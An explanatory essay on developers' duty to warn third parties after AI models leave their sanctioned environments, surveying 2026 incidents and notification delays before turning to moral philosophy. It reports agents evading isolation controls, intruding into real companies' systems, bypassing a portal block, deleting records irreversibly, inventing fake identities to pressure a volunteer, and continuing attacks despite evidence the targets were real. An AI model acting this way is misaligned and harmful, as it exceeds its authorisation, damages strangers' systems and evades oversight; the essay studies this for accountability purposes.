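# The duty of AI developers to warn others when a model leaves its environment

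## Escapes, warnings and the people involved

A duty to warn is a moral or legal obligation to tell someone of a danger they do not know about. Lawyers have long argued over when therapists, landowners and manufacturers have this duty. In 2026 the same question arose for companies that train AI models, after several found that their models had entered other people's computers.

A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The risk comes mostly from models that work as agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals by taking actions on their own, with little human oversight. An agent with internet access can log in, download, post and delete. If it leaves its environment, it may leak strangers' passwords or alter their records without their knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world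 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models from the company's Claude family had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed.

Accident law has long dealt with questions like whether the developer must warn that stranger, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't, but few of them are settled for AI.

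### What counts as an escape

A model's sanctioned environment consists of the systems, networks and accounts in which its developer, or a business using the model, has authorised it to act. An escape is any case in which the model acts outside that environment, though only some cases resemble a deliberate breakout.

A model most clearly leaves its environment when it breaks through a barrier meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

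Other models get out through a path that someone left open by mistake. Anthropic puts its own cases in this category. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left machines online that both believed were isolated from the internet. The contrast with OpenAI's cases is only in how the models got out. Once online, the Claude models exploited weak passwords and other basic security lapses to get into real companies' systems, and it can hardly matter to those companies how the models reached the internet.

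A model can also exceed its permission while doing a task that someone properly gave it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), drew attention to an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes for a user. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The early bookings were misbehaviour inside an account the assistant had a right to use. The assistant went outside that account when it removed the other customer, whose place on the list was not the user's to give away.

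Self-exfiltration is much narrower and means that the model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. While the weights remain only on the developer's machines, the developer can end an escape by switching those machines off, though this does not undo damage already done. A copy elsewhere would keep running. Anthropic reported no self-exfiltration in any of the three cases it disclosed in July.

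Escape is a much broader idea than "loss of control", the more common term in writing on AI risk. Loss of control has no agreed meaning, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that existing definitions differ in several ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication among the possible sources of the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which covers only systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

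That threshold suits planning for catastrophes, which is Gruetzemacher's purpose for it. It would be a poor trigger for warnings, because a developer can stop a run within an hour and still leave a stranger's passwords publicly exposed.

### Hard cases

In the tests just described, Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they were in a simulation when the machines they attacked were real. Its staff had authorised attacks only on fictional companies inside a closed test network. The attacks on real companies' servers were therefore escapes, regardless of whether the models treated the servers as real.

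Leaving the model's beliefs out of the definition is practical because nobody can establish them quickly. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic weakened that claim in a later, longer assessment. Its researchers had rerun parts of the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model's behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. The company now attributes much of what happened to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

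Work of this sort takes weeks, and a company whose credentials have leaked needs to know well before it is finished. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluation organisation, scores each case for "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Whether the agent acted knowingly matters for studying how models behave, but not for deciding whom to contact.

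Escapes are harder to define when a model is allowed to browse the web. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to certain information. The agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. OpenAI was entitled to let its agent browse, but only the owner of restricted files can grant access to them. A browsing agent's sanctioned environment therefore excludes anything a site's owner has closed to it. The agent may also have visited three other Australian government sites, but the deputy prime minister said that those interactions appeared to be entirely normal and had reached only public information, so they were not escapes.

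The rule is awkward in minor cases. An agent that ignores a site's paywall, request limit or notice asking automated visitors to stay away counts as having escaped, but few people would expect the developer to warn anyone about it. Calling something an escape only raises the question of whether to give a warning, and the answer depends on the danger.

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst run, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* says this was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox, the sealed-off machine in which it ran, because staff had deliberately allowed internet access. That is correct about the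 sandbox. But AISI had allowed the access so that the agents could download tools, and it calls what they did online "unsanctioned". If the boundary is what the agents were authorised to do, rather than the sandbox, they crossed it.

Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, a point that Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, highlighted from AISI's account. The lack of an explicit ban did not give the agents permission to use strangers' projects and inboxes.

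Theft of a model's weights falls outside the definition of an escape, because the thief decides to take the weights and where to run them, so a human has made every decision that matters. The developer may still owe people a warning, and the danger may be greater than in most escapes, but the argument for a warning would rest on an outsider's crime and the quality of the developer's security. If the model had sent its weights to the same computer itself, that would be self-exfiltration.

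### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the model. An operator builds a product or service on it, and a user, who may be a person or a firm, gives it tasks through that product. Developers also work with evaluation partners, which are outside firms that build or run tests of a model. One is Irregular, the firm behind the tests in which Claude reached the internet. AISI is a public body, but it plays much the same role when it tests other people's models.

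The European Union's AI Act divides the chain into model providers, system providers and deployers, who correspond only roughly to developers, operators and users. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what these parties know. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility fragments because so many parties help build and run the agent.

Warning others can be difficult because the relevant information may be split among several parties. An evaluation partner may know how the test network connects to the outside, while the developer holds the transcripts. An operator may know which customer accounts the agent could open. In the gym case, the user and the gym were the first able to notice, and the company that trained the model may never have heard of the incident. Warning is simpler when one company fills several roles. OpenAI, for example,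 had both trained the agent that entered the Medicare portal and set it to work.

A third party is anyone outside these relationships whose systems, data or safety the model has affected or may affect. They can be pictured in three rings around the escape.

The group closest to an escape is the affected, meaning those the model has already reached, even if they were not its targets. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. The model had no information about the systems' owners. One was a security company, which lost credentials as a result.

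The exposed are those who face the same danger, although as far as anyone knows it has not yet reached them. Another Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one, and the owners of any others with the same weakness were exposed. So is anyone who runs software with a flaw that an escaping model has exploited, and perhaps any other developer that rents test networks from the same partner. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a briefing for the Australian law firm Allens, Bloch goes further and says that every organisation is at risk from somebody else's agent, especially if it holds information the agent could use. That is probably true, but a category that includes everybody doesn't help a developer decide whom to warn. It is more useful to count as exposed only those identified by a specific feature, such as having the same flaw, leaked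 password or supplier.

The public is the group least directly involved. It includes customers choosing a product, researchers and legislators, who have an interest in knowing what happened but usually have nothing to fix immediately.

### Warnings, incident reports and public disclosures

Developers and journalists tend to say that a company "disclosed" or "notified" without making clear who was told what. A warning goes to someone at risk and has to contain information they can use to protect themselves. An incident report goes to a public authority so that officials can investigate, spot patterns or step in. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require such reports for events they class as critical safety incidents. A public disclosure, such as a blog post or a technical report, is addressed to everyone, so that others can learn from what happened and hold the developer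 accountable.

In the summer of 2026, AISI alerted GitHub, the platform where the agents had been active, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. AISI also briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre, Out-Law News reported. It published its account after speaking to GitHub.

A developer can warn the affected company, report to the government or publish an account of the incident without doing the other two. Suppose a developer called Larkfield is testing a model, which copies staff passwords from a dental supplies wholesaler and leaves them on a public file-sharing site. If Larkfield told only the wholesaler, the wholesaler could change the passwords within hours, but regulators and other developers would learn nothing. If Larkfield only filed a form with a state agency, the passwords would still work for anyone who found them. If it only published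 a candid blog post about "a third-party company", researchers would learn about the incident, but the wholesaler might never see the post and wouldn't recognise itself if it did.

Whether a notice counts as a warning depends more on the recipient's role than on what kind of organization it is. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister complained about how long OpenAI had taken to notify his government. He was speaking for the portal's owner, so the late notice was a warning, even though the recipient was a state.

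Developers' own policies reflect the separation, sometimes to the disadvantage of third parties. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, issued in September 2026, is about public disclosure. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The newspaper mentions possible notice to third parties in its account of the slow track, which is for complex cases and has no fixed timetable.

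Coordinated vulnerability disclosure can also be mistaken for a warning. In this practice, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists circumstances in which the company may go public, including when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the maker does not respond. The private report goes to whoever can repair the software. A developer could therefore follow the practice fully without ever contacting a firm whose machines a model has already entered through the flaw.

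### Negligence in outline

Much of the law on warnings belongs to negligence, the branch of civil law under which people recover money for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. A claimant has to prove all four elements of negligence, which are duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of reasonable care, and breached it by falling short of what a reasonable person or company would have done in its position. Causation usually requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote a consequence of it. Damage is harm of a kind that the law compensates.

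Suppose Larkfield tells nobody, and three weeks later a criminal finds the passwords and empties the wholesaler's account. The wholesaler might claim that Larkfield was careless both in letting the model out and in failing to give a warning afterwards. For the failure to warn, it would have to show that Larkfield owed a warning to a company with which it had no dealings, that three weeks was unreasonably long, that the wholesaler would have changed its passwords if warned, and that its financial loss was of a kind the court will compensate. If the theft had happened before Larkfield discovered the escape, this claim would fail on causation, because no warning could have arrived in time, but the claim about letting the model out would remain.

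## Who was told, and when, in the incidents of 2026

A claim like the wholesaler's depends on when the model acted, when its developer found out and when the victim heard. For most of the incidents of 2026, at least one of these dates is missing or approximate. The developers supplied most of the dates, and some became public only because journalists, outside researchers or an Australian senator asked.

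The date the developer learned of an incident is the hardest of the three to establish. A company may hold the log of an intrusion for months before anyone reads it, and an engineer may notice odd behaviour without realising that it involves someone else's server. It makes sense to count a developer as knowing of an incident once its staff recognised that its model had acted on somebody else's systems, and to treat anything earlier as a signal that might have led them to look.

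### Hugging Face

OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. According to the technical report OpenAI published afterwards, the models ran their own code on 41 production server workers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face's users were also affected. One agent downloaded a private file from a user's account, and others copied private data into public repositories.

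Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then published an account on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI's staff did not yet connect this with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on July 21.

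OpenAI told Hugging Face about as quickly as it could once it knew. But by then the intrusion was a week old and Hugging Face had contained it, so the message came too late to prevent the main damage. Hugging Face did learn from it who the intruder was, and the investigators gained access to someone who held the rest of the evidence. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

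In the same update, dated July 28, OpenAI reported that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of these services directly. It did not say whether anyone would tell the account holders, who are usually different people and would need to change the exposed passwords.

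OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May. Around May 26, one internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet when it was not supposed to. The same day, agents used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. On June 27, a security tool flagged activity in the research network. The on-call responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue. By July 5, the agents had taken administrator control of an internal service and overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, four days before the intrusion began.

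OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time how much the agents' messages to each other mattered. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Either stopping the test or warning Hugging Face at that point would have helped. The alert would more likely have led OpenAI to stop the test, because staff would have had to work out where the agents were heading before they could warn Hugging Face.

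This account of what OpenAI's staff understood, and when, relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed how the agents behaved, but Redwood Research said that OpenAI's investigation process was outside the review's scope. Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the reviewers also had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

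### RubyGems and the German wiki

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had caused trouble on other sites, whose owners did not know where it came from.

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Infosecurity Magazine reported that agents began flooding it with malicious packages on May 11, forcing it to suspend new sign-ups for several days. The agents used the packages mainly to fetch documents from British local government websites. The documents were already public, so researchers were baffled by the motive.

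The agents ran their own code on the servers of a related site, RubyDoc.info, and tried to steal RubyGems users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw. It is unclear whether the theft succeeded, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

RubyGems knew at once that it was under attack, and a member of its security team said so publicly on May 12. Nobody identified the attacker until September 11, 123 days after the first packages appeared. That day the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, published evidence pointing to OpenAI, including hundreds of packages with "oai" in their name or author field. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and described their tasks as benign. The researchers understood from conversations with people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told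 the organization.

An earlier warning could have helped RubyGems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that RubyGems fixed the flaw only in July, more than two months after the agents had tried to exploit it. OpenAI's logs would presumably have shown which flaw it was and whether any keys had leaked. Willison sees two possibilities and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems. The remedy for the first failure is to search the records, since a company can't warn anyone about an attack it hasn't found. The second would be a decision not to warn a known victim. OpenAI's confirmation did not settle which had happened, and the company said only that its review was continuing.

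There is more evidence about what OpenAI knew in the case of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the chronology that the Nightingale researchers rebuilt from the site's edit history. Agents first managed to write to the wiki on May 24 and went on to make roughly 17,000 posts, in which they swapped answers to test questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups. On June 21, visitors using addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day.

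The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the activity and shut it down. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent alternative. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published on September 4, Seetharaman and Satter cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI has not said when it learned. It therefore learned of the activity sometime between June 21 and August, and only a few engineers may have known at the earlier date.

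OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on September 5. Four days later Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the company had not contacted him. This was 108 days after the first post and 80 days after the visits from OpenAI's network. The reporters could not reach the person who runs DseWiki, whom OpenAI might have contacted instead. When they asked OpenAI whether it was contacting site owners, it did not answer directly.

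On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived, Nolan reported.

The known harm was small, though the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. One outside security researcher thought some of the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Investigators soon found traces of the same agents on at least ten more sites. Individual counts ran to 18 and 23, but Satter and Seetharaman could not verify each of them. The sites included link shorteners at two universities and a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. Much of the agents' activity was closer to spam than to an attack. But a teacher with an old wiki has no security team and might never work out why strange messages had appeared on it.

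### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the best documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline in Australian time. Early on June 19 (still June 18 in the United States), the agent got into the statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs and had recorded it internally by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

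The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia staff found it during a daily check of the mailbox at 2.12 pm on September 11, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They handled it as they would a tip about a flaw. They began validating it on Monday, September 14, and confirmed on Tuesday that the vulnerability existed. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

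The message was reasonably informative. OpenAI explained that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server and had used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files and create a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had touched patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described the subject as a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to a mailbox that may receive many kinds of reports. An employee skimming it could have missed that the model had already used the flaw.

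The agency's slow handling caused days of the delay, and OpenAI's caused weeks. OpenAI may have spent some of that time working through a very large number of other cases. But its staff had recorded the incident by August 12, and the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

### The tests that Irregular built

Anthropic moved much faster once it started looking. It began reviewing transcripts on Thursday, July 23, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. According to its July 30 post, it had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified Irregular and the three organisations three days later, after the weekend, on Monday, July 27. One of the three organisations had not yet replied when the post appeared.

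The earliest intrusion was in April, between 88 and 117 days before the warning. Anthropic admitted that both it and Irregular could have caught the problem by reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic's first account of the harm was incomplete. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from one company and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In its September assessment, it said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company relying on the July post would have changed its passwords but not thought to look for missing records, although Anthropic may have told it more in private.

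The malicious software package was available for about an hour. Anthropic told the team that runs the registry about it and also contacted the security company whose credentials the model stole. In July, Anthropic did not say whether it had traced the owners of the other 14 systems that had run the package.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the company's quick first scan had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had obtained credentials and administrator access at a third party, altered settings and read personal information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

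Anthropic disclosed this case on September 9 and said it had notified all affected parties, but did not say when. It found the incident only in August, so the victim had waited at least six months to be told. Anthropic says it missed the case earlier partly because it wanted to disclose the July cases quickly. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other incident of similar or worse severity. The quick scan still looks like the right choice, because waiting for a complete one would have delayed notice to three organisations by weeks.

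Irregular had also run tests for other developers. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). This was separate from the Hugging Face incident. The next day, Meta confirmed a case of its own, which the news site The Information had already reported. Meta's model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems and, according to The Information, made changes inside them.

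Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta said Irregular had told it about the breach and that Meta would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta did not say in its statement whether anyone had told the company that was breached.

Google's case is better documented, except for the timing of the warning. In May, Gemini models got into the systems of three companies, one by guessing passwords and the other two with credentials found in a public repository. Irregular told Google in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It also said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

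It is not clear who told the affected companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that her team contacted them. In the statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware", which could mean that Irregular told them. Irregular said that the affected entities had been contacted during the investigation, but did not say when or by whom.

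Google said it did not publish the incident because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. It also compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look, and the three victims had not. Google's reasons also apply only to public disclosure. Google says it did warn the victims and report to the government, so the main remaining complaint is that nobody can check how soon it did so.

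The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave notice of an incident, though as the tester rather than the developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model that acted against real people and organisations in AISI's July test as Claude Mythos 5. AISI told GitHub before publishing on August 4, so GitHub heard within five weeks of the test.

### The delays compared

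The table gives a range wherever a company has named only a month. "Notice" means a message to the affected party.

| Incident | Model acted | Developer knew | Notice | Days from act to notice | Days from knowledge to notice | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, directly | 7–9 | Under 1 | Hugging Face |
| RubyGems | From May 11 | Not stated | None known before the researchers' report of September 11 | At least 123 | Unknown | RubyGems; outside researchers identified OpenAI |
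| German wiki | From May 24 | Between June 21 and August | Host had heard nothing by September 9 | At least 108 | Possibly 80 or more | A moderator; outside researchers identified OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, by email to a public mailbox | 83 | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three cases | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27; one organisation not reached at first | 88–117 for the earliest | 3 | Anthropic |
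| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | 182–251 | At most 39 | Anthropic |
| Google | May | Late July | By September 18 | About 50–140 | At most about 59 | Irregular told Google |
| Meta | Not stated | By August 5 | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Irregular told Meta |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Not stated | By August 4 | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated |

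Most of the long delays between act and notice built up before the developer knew about the act. Anthropic sent notice of its April intrusion about three months or more after the event, but within three days of discovering it. A rule requiring only prompt warning after discovery would therefore have brought that notice forward by at most three days. The victim would have benefited far more if someone had been reading the transcripts in April.

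The delay after discovery is shorter, but it is easier to blame on a decision. Anthropic took three days to notify three organisations, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify one Australian agency. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which reviewed far more material and found far more people to contact. But Anthropic wrote to its victims before it had finished investigating, and there is no explanation in the Medicare record of why OpenAI could not have done the same.

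### How the incidents came to light

Some victims had noticed nothing and learned only from the developer that there was something to repair. This was true of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30, and apparently of Services Australia, whose staff needed several days to confirm that the flaw OpenAI described was real.

Hugging Face, RubyGems and the wiki's moderator had all noticed the intruder themselves but had no explanation for what they saw. RubyGems could remove packages and close sign-ups, but it could not tell whether it was dealing with criminals who would come back, or which keys the intruder had obtained. The developer could have answered such questions because it had the agents' records. A warning can therefore still be useful after a victim has detected an intrusion, though it is less urgent.

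Several developers looked for incidents of their own only after another company's became public. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited it as the reason. Irregular alerted Google in the same period. Incidents from January, April and May therefore came to light between late July and September. The disclosures began after Hugging Face caught the intruder and said so publicly. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker defences, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI's own alarm of July 19 would still have gone off, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI's network.

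Outsiders made many of the other incidents public. Independent researchers revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases, and Meta and Google confirmed theirs after reporters had the story. We can tell little from this about whether the victims had been told privately, but it does mean that the public list of incidents is probably weighted towards those that left traces on open websites, where researchers could find them. An intrusion into a private database leaves no traces that outsiders can search for, so its victims depend most on the developer to tell them.

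### OpenAI's reasons for silence, and the reply

OpenAI defended its handling of the wiki mainly by describing how it had classified the episode. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had "historically" treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to write about in technical publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it damaged both companies' security, whereas it saw the wiki as another example of behaviour its research had already documented. It added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases, and promised a framework of its own.

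OpenAI also said that the wiki episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident. Four people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The public evidence does not show who is right.

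The classification argument is a somewhat convincing explanation of why OpenAI published nothing, since developers see models cheat on tests all the time and announcing every instance separately would be tedious. It is much less convincing as a reason not to contact the people affected. The wiki's operator was deleting thousands of pages by hand, however OpenAI's researchers classified the behaviour. A paragraph in a research publication would not have told the operator who was responsible or whether the posts would resume. The lack of an industry standard is not a good reason either, because OpenAI could have sent the operator a short email without one.

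OpenAI's critics objected mainly to the lack of public disclosure. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure had limits and that the law should require companies to disclose. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9 that the agents' activity was more sprawling and significant than the company had previously disclosed.

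Leitner, the wiki's host, was more forgiving of the agents than of the company. He said the people and organisations behind the machine were responsible.

OpenAI has since moved towards its critics' position. On September 25 it said that it had notified dozens of third parties and was notifying more as its review continued, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Governments, universities and public agencies run some of the sites, and newspapers reported that three American federal bodies were among those affected. OpenAI now notifies owners when a model may have bypassed security controls or made a service less available, and when misaligned behaviour has harmed a site in other ways, such as by leaving posts on a public wiki that somebody has to clean up. It generally withholds names where it thinks the affected parties need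 protection, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has notified DseWiki's operator.

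## The moral case for owing a warning

OpenAI now notifies site owners as a matter of policy, but a company can change its policies. If it owed the owners notice anyway, RubyGems and the German wiki had a fair complaint before any policy existed. A simple argument that developers do owe such notice has four premises:

1. The developer created the danger.
2. The person in danger does not know about it.
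3. A warning would let that person avoid the harm or reduce it.
4. Warning costs the developer little compared with the harm.

If all four are true, the developer owes that person a warning. This conclusion also relies on a principle most people accept in ordinary life, that those who endanger others should take easy steps to prevent the harm. For example, a driver whose load of timber has spilled across a dark road should flag down the next car.

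### The developer and the bystander

A passing motorist who comes across the timber should also flag down the next car. *The Duty Problem*, a textbook chapter on tort law, describes someone who walks past a stranger lying unconscious and face down in a puddle, and calls this morally deplorable even though the common law imposes no general duty to rescue. A developer would therefore have some reason to warn people of a danger it had nothing to do with, and it has a stronger reason when it created the danger.

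Philosophers use a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls Poisoner to test how much stronger the duty to warn is for someone who created the danger. A woman has put lethal poison in a teapot, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. She could save five strangers from drowning, but she can't do both. Jason Hanna, who discusses the case, thinks she must warn the man. But someone who had poisoned nobody and could save either the one or the five ought to save the five.

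But the man's claim on her has limits. Suppose she can reach him only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain path. Hanna thinks she must not drive over that person, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If staying silent were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she ought to drive on. So her duty to warn seems weaker than the duty not to kill, though stricter than a bystander's duty to rescue.

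It is hard to explain why the poisoner's silence should be worse than a bystander's but not as bad as killing. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports Hanna's finding that arguments for ranking her silence below killing tend to make it no worse than a bystander's, while arguments for ranking it above a bystander's tend to make it as bad as killing. The philosopher Ingmar Persson finds something self-indulgent in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. That objection seems weaker from the victim's side, because the poisoner is the only person the man with the teacup can accuse of putting him in danger.

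This gives a developer with few investigators a reason to contact the owners of systems its model broke into before reporting flaws the model only noticed elsewhere, even if there are more of those flaws. The developer would also need a separate justification for harming someone else to deliver a warning, for instance by reading a stranger's private files to find an address.

The difference between doing harm and allowing it does not depend on intention, since a driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed them. So although the poisoner meant to kill and developers did not mean their models to attack anyone, this does not show that developers merely allowed the harm. The model's own part in events is harder to account for. Fiona Woollard, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, has argued that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly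 on norms that do not exist yet. It may be too early to say that a developer whose model wrecks a server has itself done the damage. But the argument for a warning depends only on the weaker claim that the developer helped to create the danger, and a company that trained the model and set it running plainly did.

The duty to warn is less clear when the model finds a weakness that was already there. A model that posts a firm's passwords on a public site creates a new danger, whereas one that discovers an old flaw in a widely used program mostly gives its developer knowledge of an existing danger. The developer is then closer to a bystander who knows of a danger to others who run the program. It should still warn them if it can do so easily, but they have a weaker claim to a warning than the firm whose passwords its model exposed.

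### What a warning gives people

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, offers the best-known account of how a warning changes what people can complain about. He is a contractualist, so he judges a policy by whether its supporters can justify it to each person on grounds that person could not reasonably reject. His main example first appeared in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, and he returned to it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

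Town officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes. If they leave it, it will seep into the water supply, but digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who are outdoors nearby. The officials choose a remote new site and fence off both places. They wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks when few people are about, and use every channel they can to tell residents to stay indoors.

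Some people are harmed anyway. One man never hears the warnings and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch. The officials did all they could reasonably be expected to do for both of them, but the man's case seems different because he never had the chance to choose to stay at home.

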